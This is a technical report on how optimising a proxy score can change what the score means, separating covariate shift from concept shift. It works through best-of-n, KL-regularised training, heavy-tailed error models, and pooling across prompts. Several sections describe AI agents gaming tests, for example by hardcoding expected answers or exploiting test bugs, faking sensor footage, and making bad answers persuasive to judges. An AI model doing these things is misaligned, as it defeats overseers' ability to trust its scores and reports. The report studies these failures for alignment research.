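# When optimising a proxy score changes what the score means: covariate shift and concept shift caused by an agent's policy

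## What it means for a score to stay valid under a new policy

A proxy score is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal they cannot easily measure. Schools use exam marks as a proxy for learning, and software teams use automated tests as a proxy for whether a program does its job. People come to trust such a score after somebody checks a batch of past outcomes for both the score and the goal and finds that the two tend to go together. Trouble can start when somebody optimises the score, for example by paying staff for it or by training a machine learning system to raise it, because the outcomes change and the check covered only the old ones.

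A new policy can have two different effects. In covariate shift, high scores may become more common while each score remains as good a sign of the goal as it was before. In concept shift, the same score becomes a better or worse sign of the goal. The best-known sentence on the subject does not distinguish between the two.

### Goodhart's remark

The sentence comes from central banking. Goodhart (1997) recounts in *Whither Now?* that the Bank of England asked him around 1970 to find out whether the British public's demand for money followed a predictable relationship with incomes and interest rates. It seemed to, and the Bank used the finding as one argument for dropping its direct limits on bank lending in 1971 and relying on interest rates instead. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits. Goodhart attributes much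 of this to the policy change, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering far more attractive interest rates. Broad money then grew much faster than incomes and interest rates could account for, so a given amount of it no longer corresponded to the same level of income.

Similar relationships broke down in most developed countries in those years. Goodhart was intrigued that the worst breakdown almost always involved the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. He made a joke of this in a footnote for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. As worded in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), it said that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

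Goodhart's law is a generalisation from a few years of monetary data. It doesn't specify which regularities collapse or what a collapse consists of, and we need some notation to answer those questions.

### Goal, score and policy

X is a full outcome, such as a program, a conversation or a day of traffic, together with its context. M is the outcome's proxy score, and G is whether the outcome meets the goal. The letters G and M come from *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between the goal and the proxy under optimisation.

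A policy is the rule an agent follows when it acts, and the agent can be a person, a firm or a piece of software. Following a policy many times produces a distribution of outcomes. The base policy is the one under which somebody checked the score against the goal. P_0 is the distribution of outcomes under the base policy, and P_new is the distribution under the policy that replaces it.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate a larger number of human drivers. The goal is a short total commute time, and the score is average vehicle speed. Under a base policy that imitates ordinary human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) with speed as the reward produced a new policy under which this correlation broke down and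 commutes were longer than under the base policy.

The quantity to watch in such a case is P(G|M), the probability that an outcome with a given score meets the goal. For a pass/fail test it amounts to two numbers, one for passes and one for fails. The overall rate at which a policy meets the goal is a weighted average of these numbers:

P(G) = sum over all scores m of P(G|M=m) × P(M=m)

A new policy can change either factor in the sum. Under covariate shift, P_new(M) differs from P_0(M), but P_new(G|M) still equals P_0(G|M). Under concept shift, P_new(G|M) differs from P_0(G|M). A score stays valid under the new policy if the conditional relationship between G and M stays the same. A valid score can still be inaccurate. For example, a test whose passes are right only 60% of the time stays valid as long as that figure remains 60%.

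Both terms come from the study of dataset shift, in which a predictive model is used on data that differ from its training data. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008) gave the field its name. It describes covariate shift as a change in the distribution of a model's inputs (the covariates, x) that leaves the probability of each output given the inputs, p(y|x), unchanged. The terms have been used inconsistently. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) collects definitions of covariate shift, including one that requires p(y|x) to change, the opposite of the usual meaning. It also proposes "concept shift" as a tidier name for what the literature usually called concept drift.

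Two adjustments are needed to apply these terms to policies, with the score as the covariate and the goal as the output. First, for problems in which the inputs determine the output, Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "concept shift" only when the distribution of inputs stays fixed. If that distribution and the relationship between inputs and output both change, they classify the case as an "other" shift, a type they considered rare and, at the time, impossible to solve. An agent that optimises a score will normally change how often each score occurs, so their definition would exclude nearly every case of interest. Concept shift here means any change in P(G|M), whether or not the distribution of scores also changes. Second, they use "covariate shift" only when the covariates causally determine the output. A test result does not cause a program to work, so only the probabilistic part of that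 definition applies here.

### One thousand outcomes, four policies

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outcomes under its base policy and each one is tested. A hundred pass, and 80 of those meet the goal. The other 900 fail, but 90 of them also meet the goal. So an outcome has an 80% chance of meeting the goal if it passes and a 10% chance if it fails, and the agent meets the goal 170 times in all.

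Now consider three new policies, each of which produces 910 passes and 90 fails.

| Policy | Passes | Passes that meet the goal | Fails | Fails that meet the goal | Outcomes that meet the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100 | 80 (80%) | 900 | 90 (10%) | 170 |
| First: covariate shift | 910 | 728 (80%) | 90 | 9 (10%) | 737 |
| Second: harmful concept shift | 910 | 80 (9%) | 90 | 9 (10%) | 89 |
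| Third: beneficial concept shift | 910 | 890 (98%) | 90 | 9 (10%) | 899 |

Each new policy yields 810 extra passes, but the policies differ in how many of these meet the goal. Under the first policy 648 do, the same 80% as before. An agent could get roughly this result through best-of-n, which means making many attempts in the old way and handing over one that passes. Under the second policy none of the extra passes meets the goal, as might happen if the agent had learned to game the test. Under the third policy all of them do, perhaps because the agent has become much better at the task.

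The forecast based on the old relationship is 737 for all three policies (80% of 910 plus 10% of 90). This is correct for the first policy, 648 too high for the second and 162 too low for the third. Under the second policy, the agent does worse than it did before optimisation, even though its pass rate has risen from 10% to 91%.

These cases can't be distinguished by their scores alone. The test results would look the same under all three policies, however many more outcomes anyone collected. To tell the cases apart, someone has to check whether outcomes from the new policy meet the goal, or know something about how that policy achieved its passing results.

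### Concept shift can be good news

A change in what a score means is not necessarily bad, although in discussions of Goodhart's law it nearly always is. The third policy also changes what a pass means, and it is the best of the policies.

Real cases of this kind are common where organisations act on predictions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospitals that use a model to predict which patients will soon be readmitted after discharge. A high-risk prediction prompts follow-up care, and if the care works, the patient is not readmitted. The care has then changed the relationship between the patient's features and readmission, as intended. The paper contrasts this with a triage system that causes covariate shift by changing which patients arrive at the hospital, while their symptoms remain as good a guide to their conditions as before.

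Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, show that concept shift can occur even if the population stays exactly the same and only the decisions change. In their simulated example a lender uses a model that predicts whether loan applicants will become homeowners. Low-income applicants have a 30% chance without a loan, and a loan multiplies their odds by ten, which makes it 81%. At first 30% of them get loans, so about 45% end up owning a home, and the model's prediction that they will not is right about 55% of the time. If the lender then raises their approval rate to 90%, some 76% of them become homeowners and the same prediction is right only 24% of the time. The forecast has become much worse because the applicants are doing much better. (Mishler and Dalmasso do see a cost. If the lender raises approvals for only one of two groups, a model that was equally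 reliable for both stops being so.)

A pass can become a more reliable sign that the goal was met even if the test's error rates don't change. In the base batch above, the test passes 80 of the 170 outcomes that meet the goal, or 47%, and 20 of the 830 that do not, or 2.4%. Suppose an agent improves until half of its outcomes meet the goal, while the test's error rates stay the same. Of 1,000 outcomes, the test will now pass about 235 good ones and 12 bad ones, so a pass means a 95% chance of success, up from 80%. Moreno-Torres and colleagues would call this prior probability shift, because the distribution of scores within each class is the same and only the proportions of the classes have changed. By the definition used here it is also concept shift, because P(G|M) has changed.

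Whether the score is still valid is a separate question from whether the new policy is good. Even when concept shift is beneficial, anyone who relies on the old relationship between the score and the outcome will underrate the new policy and might reject it.

### Valid under which distribution?

The test in the example is the same in every row of the table, so its validity cannot depend on the test alone. It also depends on the distribution of behaviour being scored. Someone who calls a score valid has some distribution in mind, usually the one they happened to check.

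Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy relative to a base policy. They argue that designers choose a score by imagining a typical range of behaviour and picking a quantity that captures the goal within it. A reward therefore counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy visits. The two rewards may differ by any amount where the base policy seldom or never goes. A stricter definition, requiring that no amount of optimisation could turn the proxy against the goal, would exclude too much to be useful. Laidlaw and colleagues cite earlier work by Skalse and others, which found that only rewards equivalent to the true reward, up to scaling, meet that requirement.

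The correlation between a score and the goal can fall even when P(G|M) stays the same, so a fall alone doesn't show that the score has lost its meaning. In the 1,000-outcome example, the correlation between passing and meeting the goal is 0.56 under the base policy. It drops to about zero under the second policy and rises to 0.83 under the third, as expected. But it also falls to 0.46 under the first policy, even though a pass and a fail each mean what they did before. This happens because the correlation depends partly on how many outcomes pass, and the first policy changes that number.

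The definitions treat the score M, not the full outcome X, as the covariate, and this choice matters. If a full outcome settles whether the goal is met, no policy can change P(G|X), so every change of policy is only covariate shift in X, but P(G|M) can still change. Suppose the 100 base passes consist of 80 programs that solve their task and 20 that have the expected answers written into them, while the second policy produces 80 of the first kind and 830 of the second. Neither kind of program has changed, but the test gives both the same mark, so the share of passing programs that solve their task falls from 80% to 9%.

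Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, works out when a score can change its meaning even though the link between the underlying features and the class stays the same. In one example, a higher value of a single numerical feature makes a positive case more likely. Tasche raises the feature's average from 0.45 to 2.5, leaves the link between feature and class unchanged, and then keeps only whether the feature exceeds a threshold. Estimates of the share of positives that rely on the old meaning of "above" and "below" are wrong at every threshold, because the cases above it now tend to lie further above it, which makes being above it stronger evidence of a positive case than before.

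Tasche then proves a general result for new distributions that contain only kinds of outcome the old one could also produce. A coarser covariate is guaranteed to inherit covariate shift from a finer one only if it is statistically sufficient, meaning that it predicts the class as well as the finer one does. This is a very demanding condition for a test score, which would have to capture everything about an outcome that bears on the goal. People use proxy scores largely because they have no such measure. A score that is not sufficient can still stay valid under a particular new policy if that policy does not change the within-score mix, P(X|M), the distribution of outcomes that share a score.

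## Why choosing by score alone preserves the relationship

Many methods take outcomes from the base policy and choose among them using only their scores. This preserves the within-score mix, and therefore P(G|M). High scores can become much more common, but an outcome that scores 0.9 is still a typical example of the base outcomes that score 0.9.

### Deriving the result

The derivation here is original rather than quoted from a paper, but each step is standard probability. Suppose the new policy multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor w, and that w depends only on the outcome's score:

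P_new(x) = P_0(x) × w(M(x))

All outcomes with score m get the same factor, so the total probability of that score changes by it too:

P_new(M=m) = P_0(M=m) × w(m)

Dividing the first line by the second gives the within-score mix, and w(m) cancels:

P_new(x|m) = P_0(x) / P_0(M=m) = P_0(x|m)

P(G|M=m) is the average, over this mix, of each outcome's chance of meeting the goal. That chance doesn't depend on which policy produced the outcome, because X already includes everything about the outcome and its context. The mix is also the same under both policies, so P_new(G|M=m) equals P_0(G|M=m) wherever w(m) is above zero. Where w(m) is zero, the new policy never produces the score, so there is nothing to compare. If the scoring involves chance, as it may when a language model is the judge, the argument still works because the recorded score counts as part of the outcome.

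The converse also holds. If a new policy produces only base outcomes and keeps their mix the same at every score, it must multiply each outcome's probability by P_new(M=m)/P_0(M=m), which depends only on the score. Any other policy changes the mix at some score. P(G|M) can still stay the same, but only if the outcomes whose share grows at each score happen to meet the goal as often as those whose share shrinks.

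### Methods that choose by score alone

Rejection sampling is the simplest case. An agent that keeps trying until an attempt passes has a factor of zero for fails and the same positive factor for every pass. Best-of-n is only slightly more complicated. Let F(m) be the share of base outcomes that score m or less, and F(m−) the share that score strictly less. The best of n independent draws has score m with probability F(m)^n − F(m−)^n, so

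w(m) = (F(m)^n − F(m−)^n) / P_0(M=m)

This assumes that the method breaks ties at random, as in the definition in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026). A method that broke ties by choosing the shortest answer, for example, would be selecting on length as well as score.

In the earlier example of 1,000 outcomes, 10% of base attempts pass. With 23 attempts per task, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9^23, or 8.9%, so best-of-23 returns a passing outcome about 91% of the time. Over 1,000 tasks, that gives 911 passes, 80% of which meet the goal, and 89 fails, 10% of which meet it. The total is 738 successes, almost the same as for the covariate-shift policy in the table (910 passes and 737 successes).

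Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study two variants of best-of-n. Soft best-of-n draws n outcomes and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). A small λ makes the choice nearly uniform, and a large λ makes it nearly best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson makes the number of draws random. We don't need to work out w for each variant. Given the scores of all the draws, each draw is a random member of the base outcomes with its score. A rule that uses only scores can't favour good outcomes over bad ones with the same score, so whichever draw it picks is still a random member of that group. This holds for any number of draws, even if the decision to continue drawing depends on the scores so far.

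The last method is a form of training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model to produce outputs that score highly on a reward model, which is a model trained to predict human judgements. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy, so the quantity to maximise is

average score − b × KL(P_new, P_0)

The KL divergence is the average, under the new policy, of log(P_new(x)/P_0(x)), and b sets the weight of the penalty on it. The objective can be rewritten as b log Z − b × KL(P_new, P*), where P*(x) = P_0(x)exp(M(x)/b)/Z and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the ideal solution is P*. It multiplies P_0(x) by exp(M(x)/b)/Z, which depends on x only through the score. In the running example, if a pass scores 1 and a fail 0, b = 0.22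 gives 91% passes and the same 737 or so successes.

Intuitively, the KL divergence splits into one part for the change in how often each score occurs and another for the change in the mix of outputs within each score. Changing the mix adds to the penalty without raising the score, so an ideal optimiser leaves it unchanged.

### Forecasting the result, including a bad one

If the relationship carries over, anyone with enough labelled base outcomes can predict what best-of-n will achieve without running it. A blog post by OpenAI describes an efficient method, which is to measure both the score and the goal on N base outcomes and rank them by score from 1 (worst) to N (best). Of the C(N, n) possible groups of n, the outcome with rank i is the best in C(i−1, n−1), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting each outcome's goal value by the share of groups in which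 it is the best, then adding these up, gives the expected result for best-of-n. The same N outcomes can be used for every n up to N.

Such a forecast shows that selection can raise the success rate only so far. In the running example, the rate cannot exceed 80%, however many attempts are made, because 20% of passes are false. *Inference Scaling FLaws* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), later published as *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, makes this point about programs resampled until they pass unit tests. Resampling cannot reduce the chance that a passing program is wrong, so that chance limits accuracy whatever the computing budget.

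The predicted success rate can also fall sharply as n grows, rather than levelling off at a ceiling. Suppose the test in the example gives a perfect score to one base outcome in 1,000, and only 5% of perfect scores meet the goal, perhaps because most of them exploit a bug in the test. Another 9.9% of outcomes get an ordinary pass, and 80% of those meet the goal. The remaining 90% fail the test as before. A single attempt meets the goal 17% of the time. Best-of-23 raises this to 72%, but best-of-1,000 succeeds only 33% of the time and best-of-5,000 only 5.5%, because the winner is increasingly likely to have a perfect score. The meaning of each score stays the same throughout, since a perfect score was also a bad sign under the base policy but was too rare to matter.

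Khalaf and colleagues produced the same pattern with a real language model. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, and scored them with a reward model. They then defined the true reward to equal the score, except among the highest-scoring responses, where it fell as the score rose. As n increased, the average true reward under best-of-n rose and then fell. They call this reward hacking, but they had fixed the relationship between score and true reward for every n, so in this report's terms it is pure covariate shift. Wahi likewise warns that a score can already have large errors close to the base policy, which optimisation exploits just by concentrating probability there.

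The old relationship is still the right one to use, because choosing by score alone preserves it. But whether a higher score is worth having depends on the shape of that relationship at the highest scores, where we usually have the least data.

### How noise shapes the top of the scale

Several papers work out this shape for a simple model in which the score is the goal plus an error, M = G + noise. G is now a quantity, such as the quality of an answer, rather than a yes or no. If G and the noise are jointly normal with mean zero, the expected goal at a given score is

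E[G|M=m] = m × (Var(G) + Cov(G, noise)) / Var(M)

If the noise is independent of the goal and equally variable, the fraction is one half, so an outcome that scores 4 has an expected goal value of 2 and one that scores 8 has an expected goal value of 4. The highest-scoring outcome is worse than its score suggests, which Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart, but a higher score still means a higher expected goal value. The fraction's numerator is the covariance between the goal and the score, so with normal distributions, any score that correlates positively with the goal under the base policy is worth raising at every level.

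*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) finds the same slope when all outcomes that score above a high threshold are kept. As the threshold rises, the correlation between score and goal among those outcomes shrinks towards zero, even though the average goal value grows without limit. The paper calls this benign Goodhart. It is another case in which a falling correlation is a poor guide to whether optimisation is helping.

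A very high score is weaker evidence of a good outcome if the noise has a heavy tail, which means that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. With normal noise, a score of 100 most likely comes from a good outcome combined with a large error, because an error big enough to produce that score on its own is so improbable. If the noise is heavy-tailed, the score is much more likely to come from one enormous error on an ordinary outcome.

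In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) formalise this with theorems about the average goal as the threshold rises. If the noise is independent of the goal, the noise has a tail lighter than any exponential, and the goal has no upper bound, the average goal rises without limit. If the noise has a heavy tail and the goal has a sufficiently lighter one, the average goal returns to its base level. They call this outcome catastrophic, although it is no worse than not optimising.

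Kwa and colleagues reach similar conclusions for training with a KL penalty. The light-tailed case follows from the formula for the ideal policy, provided the tails are thin enough for Z to be finite. The factor exp((G + noise)/b) equals exp(G/b) × exp(noise/b), so if the goal and the noise are independent, the policy raises the goal exactly as much as it would if the score were the goal itself. For heavy tails, they construct a policy that raises the probability of outcomes scoring above a very high threshold t to about c/t, for some constant c. As t grows, the average score stays high and the KL divergence approaches zero, while a light-tailed goal ends up no higher than under the base policy. The construction multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor that depends only on its score, so this failure also leaves P(G|M) unchanged.

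El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, track how the average goal changes as selection by score gets stricter, for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential noise, the average rises to a plateau. With power-law noise, which has heavier tails, it rises close to 1 and then falls back to its starting value. They estimate that with power-law noise, keeping fewer than the top 14% of candidates can be counterproductive even when the correlation between score and goal is 0.99.

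Most of these results assume that the noise is independent of the goal, and they are fragile without that assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the goal is standard normal, and the noise has variance 4 when the goal is between −1 and 1 but vanishes otherwise. The noise is never more variable than in the independent case, where selection pushes the goal up without limit. But now only mediocre outcomes can get a lucky boost, so they take over the top scores and the gains stop. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average goal as 0. Working through the integral gives 1, the top of the noisy range, but it is bounded in either case.)

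Selection can also be harmful when the error depends on the goal's value. In one case that Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse, large errors are more likely for outcomes with a low goal value, and selection drives that value to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the average goal value falls without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every goal value.

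There is a little evidence about which case applies to real reward models. Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts from the chat model Llama 7B. The scores were approximately normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. But light-tailed errors that were independent of quality would not explain why Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a decline in the goal when they heavily optimised reward model scores. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably do depend on quality, which cannot be determined from the distribution of scores alone.

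### How many times the goal can turn

Khalaf and colleagues ask more generally how the average true reward can move as n grows, without needing a model of the noise. They replace each score with its percentile u under the base policy, so that base scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The percentile of the best-of-n winner then has density n × u^(n−1).

By their theorem, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point as the strength of optimisation increases. The theorem applies to methods with a single strength setting, such as n in best-of-n, that meet two conditions. First, raising the setting must shift probability towards higher scores, so that the ratio of the new density to the old one rises with u. Second, the derivative of the log density with respect to the setting must increase with u. Best-of-n and best-of-Poisson meet both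 conditions. The true reward need only be bounded and non-negative.

That last requirement is too weak, as an original counterexample shows. Suppose the true reward is 8 for the lowest-scoring 36.8% of base outcomes, 10 between percentiles 36.8 and 90.5, 0 between percentiles 90.5 and 99, and 50 for the top 1%. The average true reward rises from 8.81 for a single draw to 8.91 for best-of-2, falls to 8.36 for best-of-8, and then climbs towards 50, so it changes direction twice. The published proof relies on a classical theorem about how often an average can change sign, but it applies the theorem to a function that changes with n, the number of draws, and the theorem does not cover this case.

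A corrected version holds for best-of-n. If r(u) is the true reward at percentile u, integration by parts gives the rate at which the average changes with n:

integral from 0 to 1 of r′(u) × (−ln u) × u^n du

Here r′(u) × (−ln u) doesn't depend on n, so the classical theorem applies, and the average has at most as many turning points as r(u). If the true reward, plotted against the score's percentile, turns at most once, then so does the average. In that case, the slopes of the true reward at the two ends of the scale determine which of the four regimes that Khalaf and colleagues name applies.

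| Regime | True reward among the lowest scores | True reward among the highest scores | Average as selection gets stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises with the score | Rises with the score | Rises throughout |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls | Rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Falls | Rises | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls | Falls | Falls throughout |

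The table needs a qualification for best-of-n because n starts at 1. If the true reward peaks at a low percentile, the turning point may fall below n = 1, and then even a second draw lowers the expected true reward.

Khalaf and colleagues use the theorem in a method called HedgeTune. The user measures the score and the true reward on a sample of base outcomes, converts the scores to percentiles, and solves for the n at which the average true reward stops rising. For soft best-of-n, the method fixes n and finds the best λ. They tested it with small reward models trained to imitate a larger one that stood in for the true reward, using 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where hacking occurred, they found settings that avoided it. When a small model's scores always conflicted with the larger one's, the best setting was not to select.

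HedgeTune can work from base outcomes because selection by score preserves the relationship. But it searches for a single peak, so in the counterexample above it could stop at best-of-2 and miss a reward of 50. El-Mhamdi and Hoang may have found a similar curve with log-normal noise. In their calculations, the average goal seemed to rise, fall and rise again, though they caution that the numerical results may be unreliable.

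Inferring the top of the curve from mild selection is also risky. *ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner et al., 2026) studies language models that solve mathematics problems while an imperfect verifier picks the answer. It proves that accuracy on each problem depends on the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the share of correct answers it accepts against the share of wrong ones as its threshold moves. Results with little computation generally can't predict results with a lot, because accuracy when choosing among many answers depends on a part of the ROC curve that barely affects accuracy when choosing among a few.

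### Where the result stops applying

Rare scores create a practical problem even when the theory holds exactly. In the example with the faulty perfect score, someone who checks 1,000 base outcomes has a 37% chance of seeing no perfect score. In that case, they would forecast a success rate of about 80% for best-of-1,000, when the true rate is 33%. The problem gets worse with stronger optimisation. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) before the true objective began to decline, and that best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws to reach the same divergence. Collecting even 100 base outcomes from the top 1 in 60,000 would take about six million samples.

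Training also only approximates the ideal policy. The formula P_0(x)exp(M(x)/b)/Z boosts outputs with the same score equally, but a neural network learns from a limited number of samples and adjusts many outputs at once. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses one way gradient training departs from the ideal. If a bad output has a mediocre score that is still above the policy's current average, training can move towards it and stall nearby, even though better outputs with higher scores exist. Wahi distinguishes what a class of policies can represent from what an optimiser finds in it. Training can also make a behaviour common when it was so unlikely under the base policy that no realistic number of draws would have found it, in which case nobody has checked what its score means.

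When outcomes depend partly on chance, an agent can't reweight them freely, even in principle, because it chooses only its actions. Suppose an honest attempt at a task passes half the time, and each of those passes meets the goal, while a trick always passes and never meets it. A base policy that makes 800 honest attempts and uses the trick 100 times gets 500 passes, of which 80% meet the goal. Best-of-n over finished attempts would keep that figure at 80%. But an agent trained to pass more often can't raise the pass rate of its honest attempts, so it has to use the trick more. If it uses the trick in half of 900 attempts, it gets 225 good passes and 450 bad ones, and only 33% of passes meet the goal. The ideal policy with a KL penalty on actions also shifts towards the trick, since it can favour an action only according to its average score. This is why the theorem of Kwa and colleagues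 about heavy tails in training assumes deterministic transitions. Text generation fits the assumption, because choosing a word adds that word to the text.

Choosing by score alone preserves the relationship between score and goal within each prompt, but the relationship may not be preserved when prompts are pooled. Best-of-n normally runs separately on each prompt, so the factor w depends on the prompt as well as the score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes the same structure for ideal training with a KL penalty. The policy reweights the answers within each prompt, using a separate constant Z for each prompt, and the overall distribution is a mixture of the results.

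An invented example with two equally common prompts shows how large the effect can be. On the easy prompt, 50% of base answers pass and 95% of passes are good. On the hard prompt, 1% of base answers pass and 20% of passes are good. Nearly all passes come from the easy prompt, so 94% of passes in the pooled data are good. Under best-of-100, the easy prompt almost always yields a pass and the hard one does so 63% of the time. The share of pooled passes that are good falls to 66%, even though it is still 95% on the easy prompt and 20% on the hard one. An ideal KL-regularised policy that multiplies the odds of a pass by 100 on both prompts has a similar effect, with about 70% of pooled passes good.

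The number of good passing answers has more than doubled, from about 48 to 108 per 200 tasks, but someone who looked only at the pooled figures would see a concept shift and might suspect that the model had learned to game the test. A forecast for best-of-n has to treat each prompt separately and then average the results, because applying the pooled 94% to the new pass rate would be far too optimistic.

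Pooling across problems is common. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) measures a verifier's calibration on the answers that best-of-n selects, one per problem. Those are the right answers to check, but a gap between confidence and accuracy in the pooled set could come from a change in which problems supply the confident answers. Distinguishing this from a change within individual problems requires labels for each prompt. *FUSE* (2026), which covers combining verifiers without labels, notes that a verifier's strength can vary from query to query and that a given query often has no correctness labels.

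## How a policy can change the relationship itself

Selection by score changes only how often each score occurs. An agent that acts in new ways can also change what lies behind a score, because P(G|m) is an average over all the outcomes that receive that score:

P_new(G|m) = sum over x of P_new(G|x) × P_new(x|m)

A policy can change either factor. It changes the within-score mix, P(x|m), when it earns the same score in new ways. It changes P(G|x) when x leaves out something that matters for the goal and that the policy affects. The previous section's derivation ruled out this second change by assuming that x includes everything relevant, but real records, such as call logs and loan applications, seldom do.

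Suppose a help desk counts a call as solved if the customer says so before hanging up, while the goal is that the problem stays fixed for a month. The log records whether staff made a full repair or used a workaround. At first, 80% of solved calls are full repairs, which last the month 90% of the time, and 20% are workarounds, which last 40% of the time. So 80% of solved calls meet the goal. The company then starts paying staff for each solved call, and workarounds rise to 60% of solved calls. This change alone would cut the success rate to 60%. But staff also start phoning customers the next day, which the log doesn't record, and workarounds now last 60% of the time. That increase in P(G|x) raises the overall rate to 72%. The overall rate alone would show a fall of 8 points, but not the 20-point loss from using more workarounds or the 12-point gain from the follow-up calls.

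### Producing a sign of the goal

An agent gains nothing by raising a score that predicts its goal but doesn't help cause it. Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, built a small simulated world to test whether standard algorithms make this mistake. A dog wants to walk in the sun. High air pressure brings sun 90% of the time, and low pressure brings rain 90% of the time. The dog can't sense the pressure, but it can read a barometer that is right 90% of the time. It can also press a button that sets the barometer to high. A walk without a coat earns 8 points in the sun and loses 8 in the rain, and each turn spent indoors loses 1.

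If the dog leaves the barometer alone, the chance of sun given a high reading is 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the dog presses the button, that chance is 50%, because the reading no longer depends on the pressure.

Ashton trained two algorithms ten times each in a version where the pressure varied at random from turn to turn. A2C, which learns only from what its current policy does, learned in every run to wait for a high reading and then go out without a coat. DQN, which learns from a store of past experience, learned in every run to press the button whenever the reading was low. DQN earned 2.05 points on average, compared with 4.15 for A2C. Ashton suspects that DQN learned this behaviour because its store doesn't record whether a button press came before a high reading.

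Under both policies, the reading is always high when the dog leaves the house. Waiting for a high reading is rejection sampling, so the relationship between the reading and the weather stays the same, and 82% of walks are sunny. Under DQN's policy, half of the walks follow a button press, and the share of sunny walks falls to 66%.

### Interfering with the measurement

The dog gains nothing by tampering with the barometer, because it wants sun, not a high reading. An agent whose reward is the reading itself has a reason to tamper. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, a post by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers an AI system that chooses actions by predicting what its sensors will show. Cameras normally show smiling people because people are happy. But if faking the footage is easier than making people happy, a search for actions that lead to footage of smiling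 people may turn up actions that fake it.

The factor in the formula that changes depends on what x contains. If x is only the footage, P(G|x) has changed, because the same footage is now a worse sign of happiness. If x also includes what happened in front of the camera, real and faked scenes are different outcomes with the same score, and the mix of outcomes with that score has changed.

The post compares this with a test for prime numbers. The Fermat test picks a random number a below n and checks whether a^n leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes for every choice of a, but so do a few composite numbers, known as Carmichael numbers. ARC is concerned about a search for a passing number that also has some property that is rare among primes and common among composites.

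Below 10,000 there are 1,229 primes and only seven Carmichael numbers, so a number picked at random from those that always pass the test has a 99.4% chance of being prime. If the number must also end in 5, only 5, 1,105 and 2,465 qualify, and only 5 is prime. The extra requirement cuts the share of primes to one in three without changing the test, because it selects among numbers with the same result. Agents nearly always have extra requirements of this kind. For instance, a programmer under time pressure wants programs that pass the tests and are also quick to write.

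Better primality tests can separate primes from Carmichael numbers. ARC hopes that, similarly, the mechanism behind real good news in AI systems can always be distinguished from the mechanism behind faked good news. The post gives about a 20% chance that a formal version of this claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

### Persuading the judge

If the measuring device is a person or a model that judges answers, an agent can raise its score by making bad answers more convincing. Bayes' rule gives the effect, and it is simplest in terms of odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

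odds(G|pass) = odds(G) × P(pass|G) / P(pass|not G)

The fraction at the end is the test's likelihood ratio. For a judge who passes 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, it is 9. If one answer in ten is good, the odds that an answer is good are 1 to 9 before judging and 1 to 1 after a pass, so P(G|pass) is 50%. If half of the answers are good, the odds after a pass are 9 to 1 and P(G|pass) is 90%. As with the improving agent in the first section, a pass means more even though the error rates are the same. Failed answers are also more likely to be good, with P(G|fail) rising from 1.2% to 10%.

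Now suppose the agent improves until half of its answers are good, but also learns to write bad answers so persuasively that the judge passes 40% of them. The likelihood ratio drops to 2.25, and P(G|pass) is 69%. That is better than the original 50%, although the judge now passes bad answers four times as often. Someone who tracked only P(G|pass) would conclude that the judge had become more reliable. (A later section covers a study by Wen and colleagues of how training affects human judges.)

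Error rates measured under the base policy may be a poor guide to error rates under the optimised policy, especially when the judge is a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the method's statistics, points out that an optimised policy may put much of its probability on outputs that were rare or absent in the human preference data. Nobody has measured the reward model's error rate on those outputs.

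The error rates stay fixed if the new policy changes only the proportions of good and bad outcomes, as in the first section's prior probability shift. *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2023) calls this induced target shift and gives the example of a population in which people copy whichever group does better under a classifier. The share of qualified people can then grow while qualified people, as a group, look the same as before.

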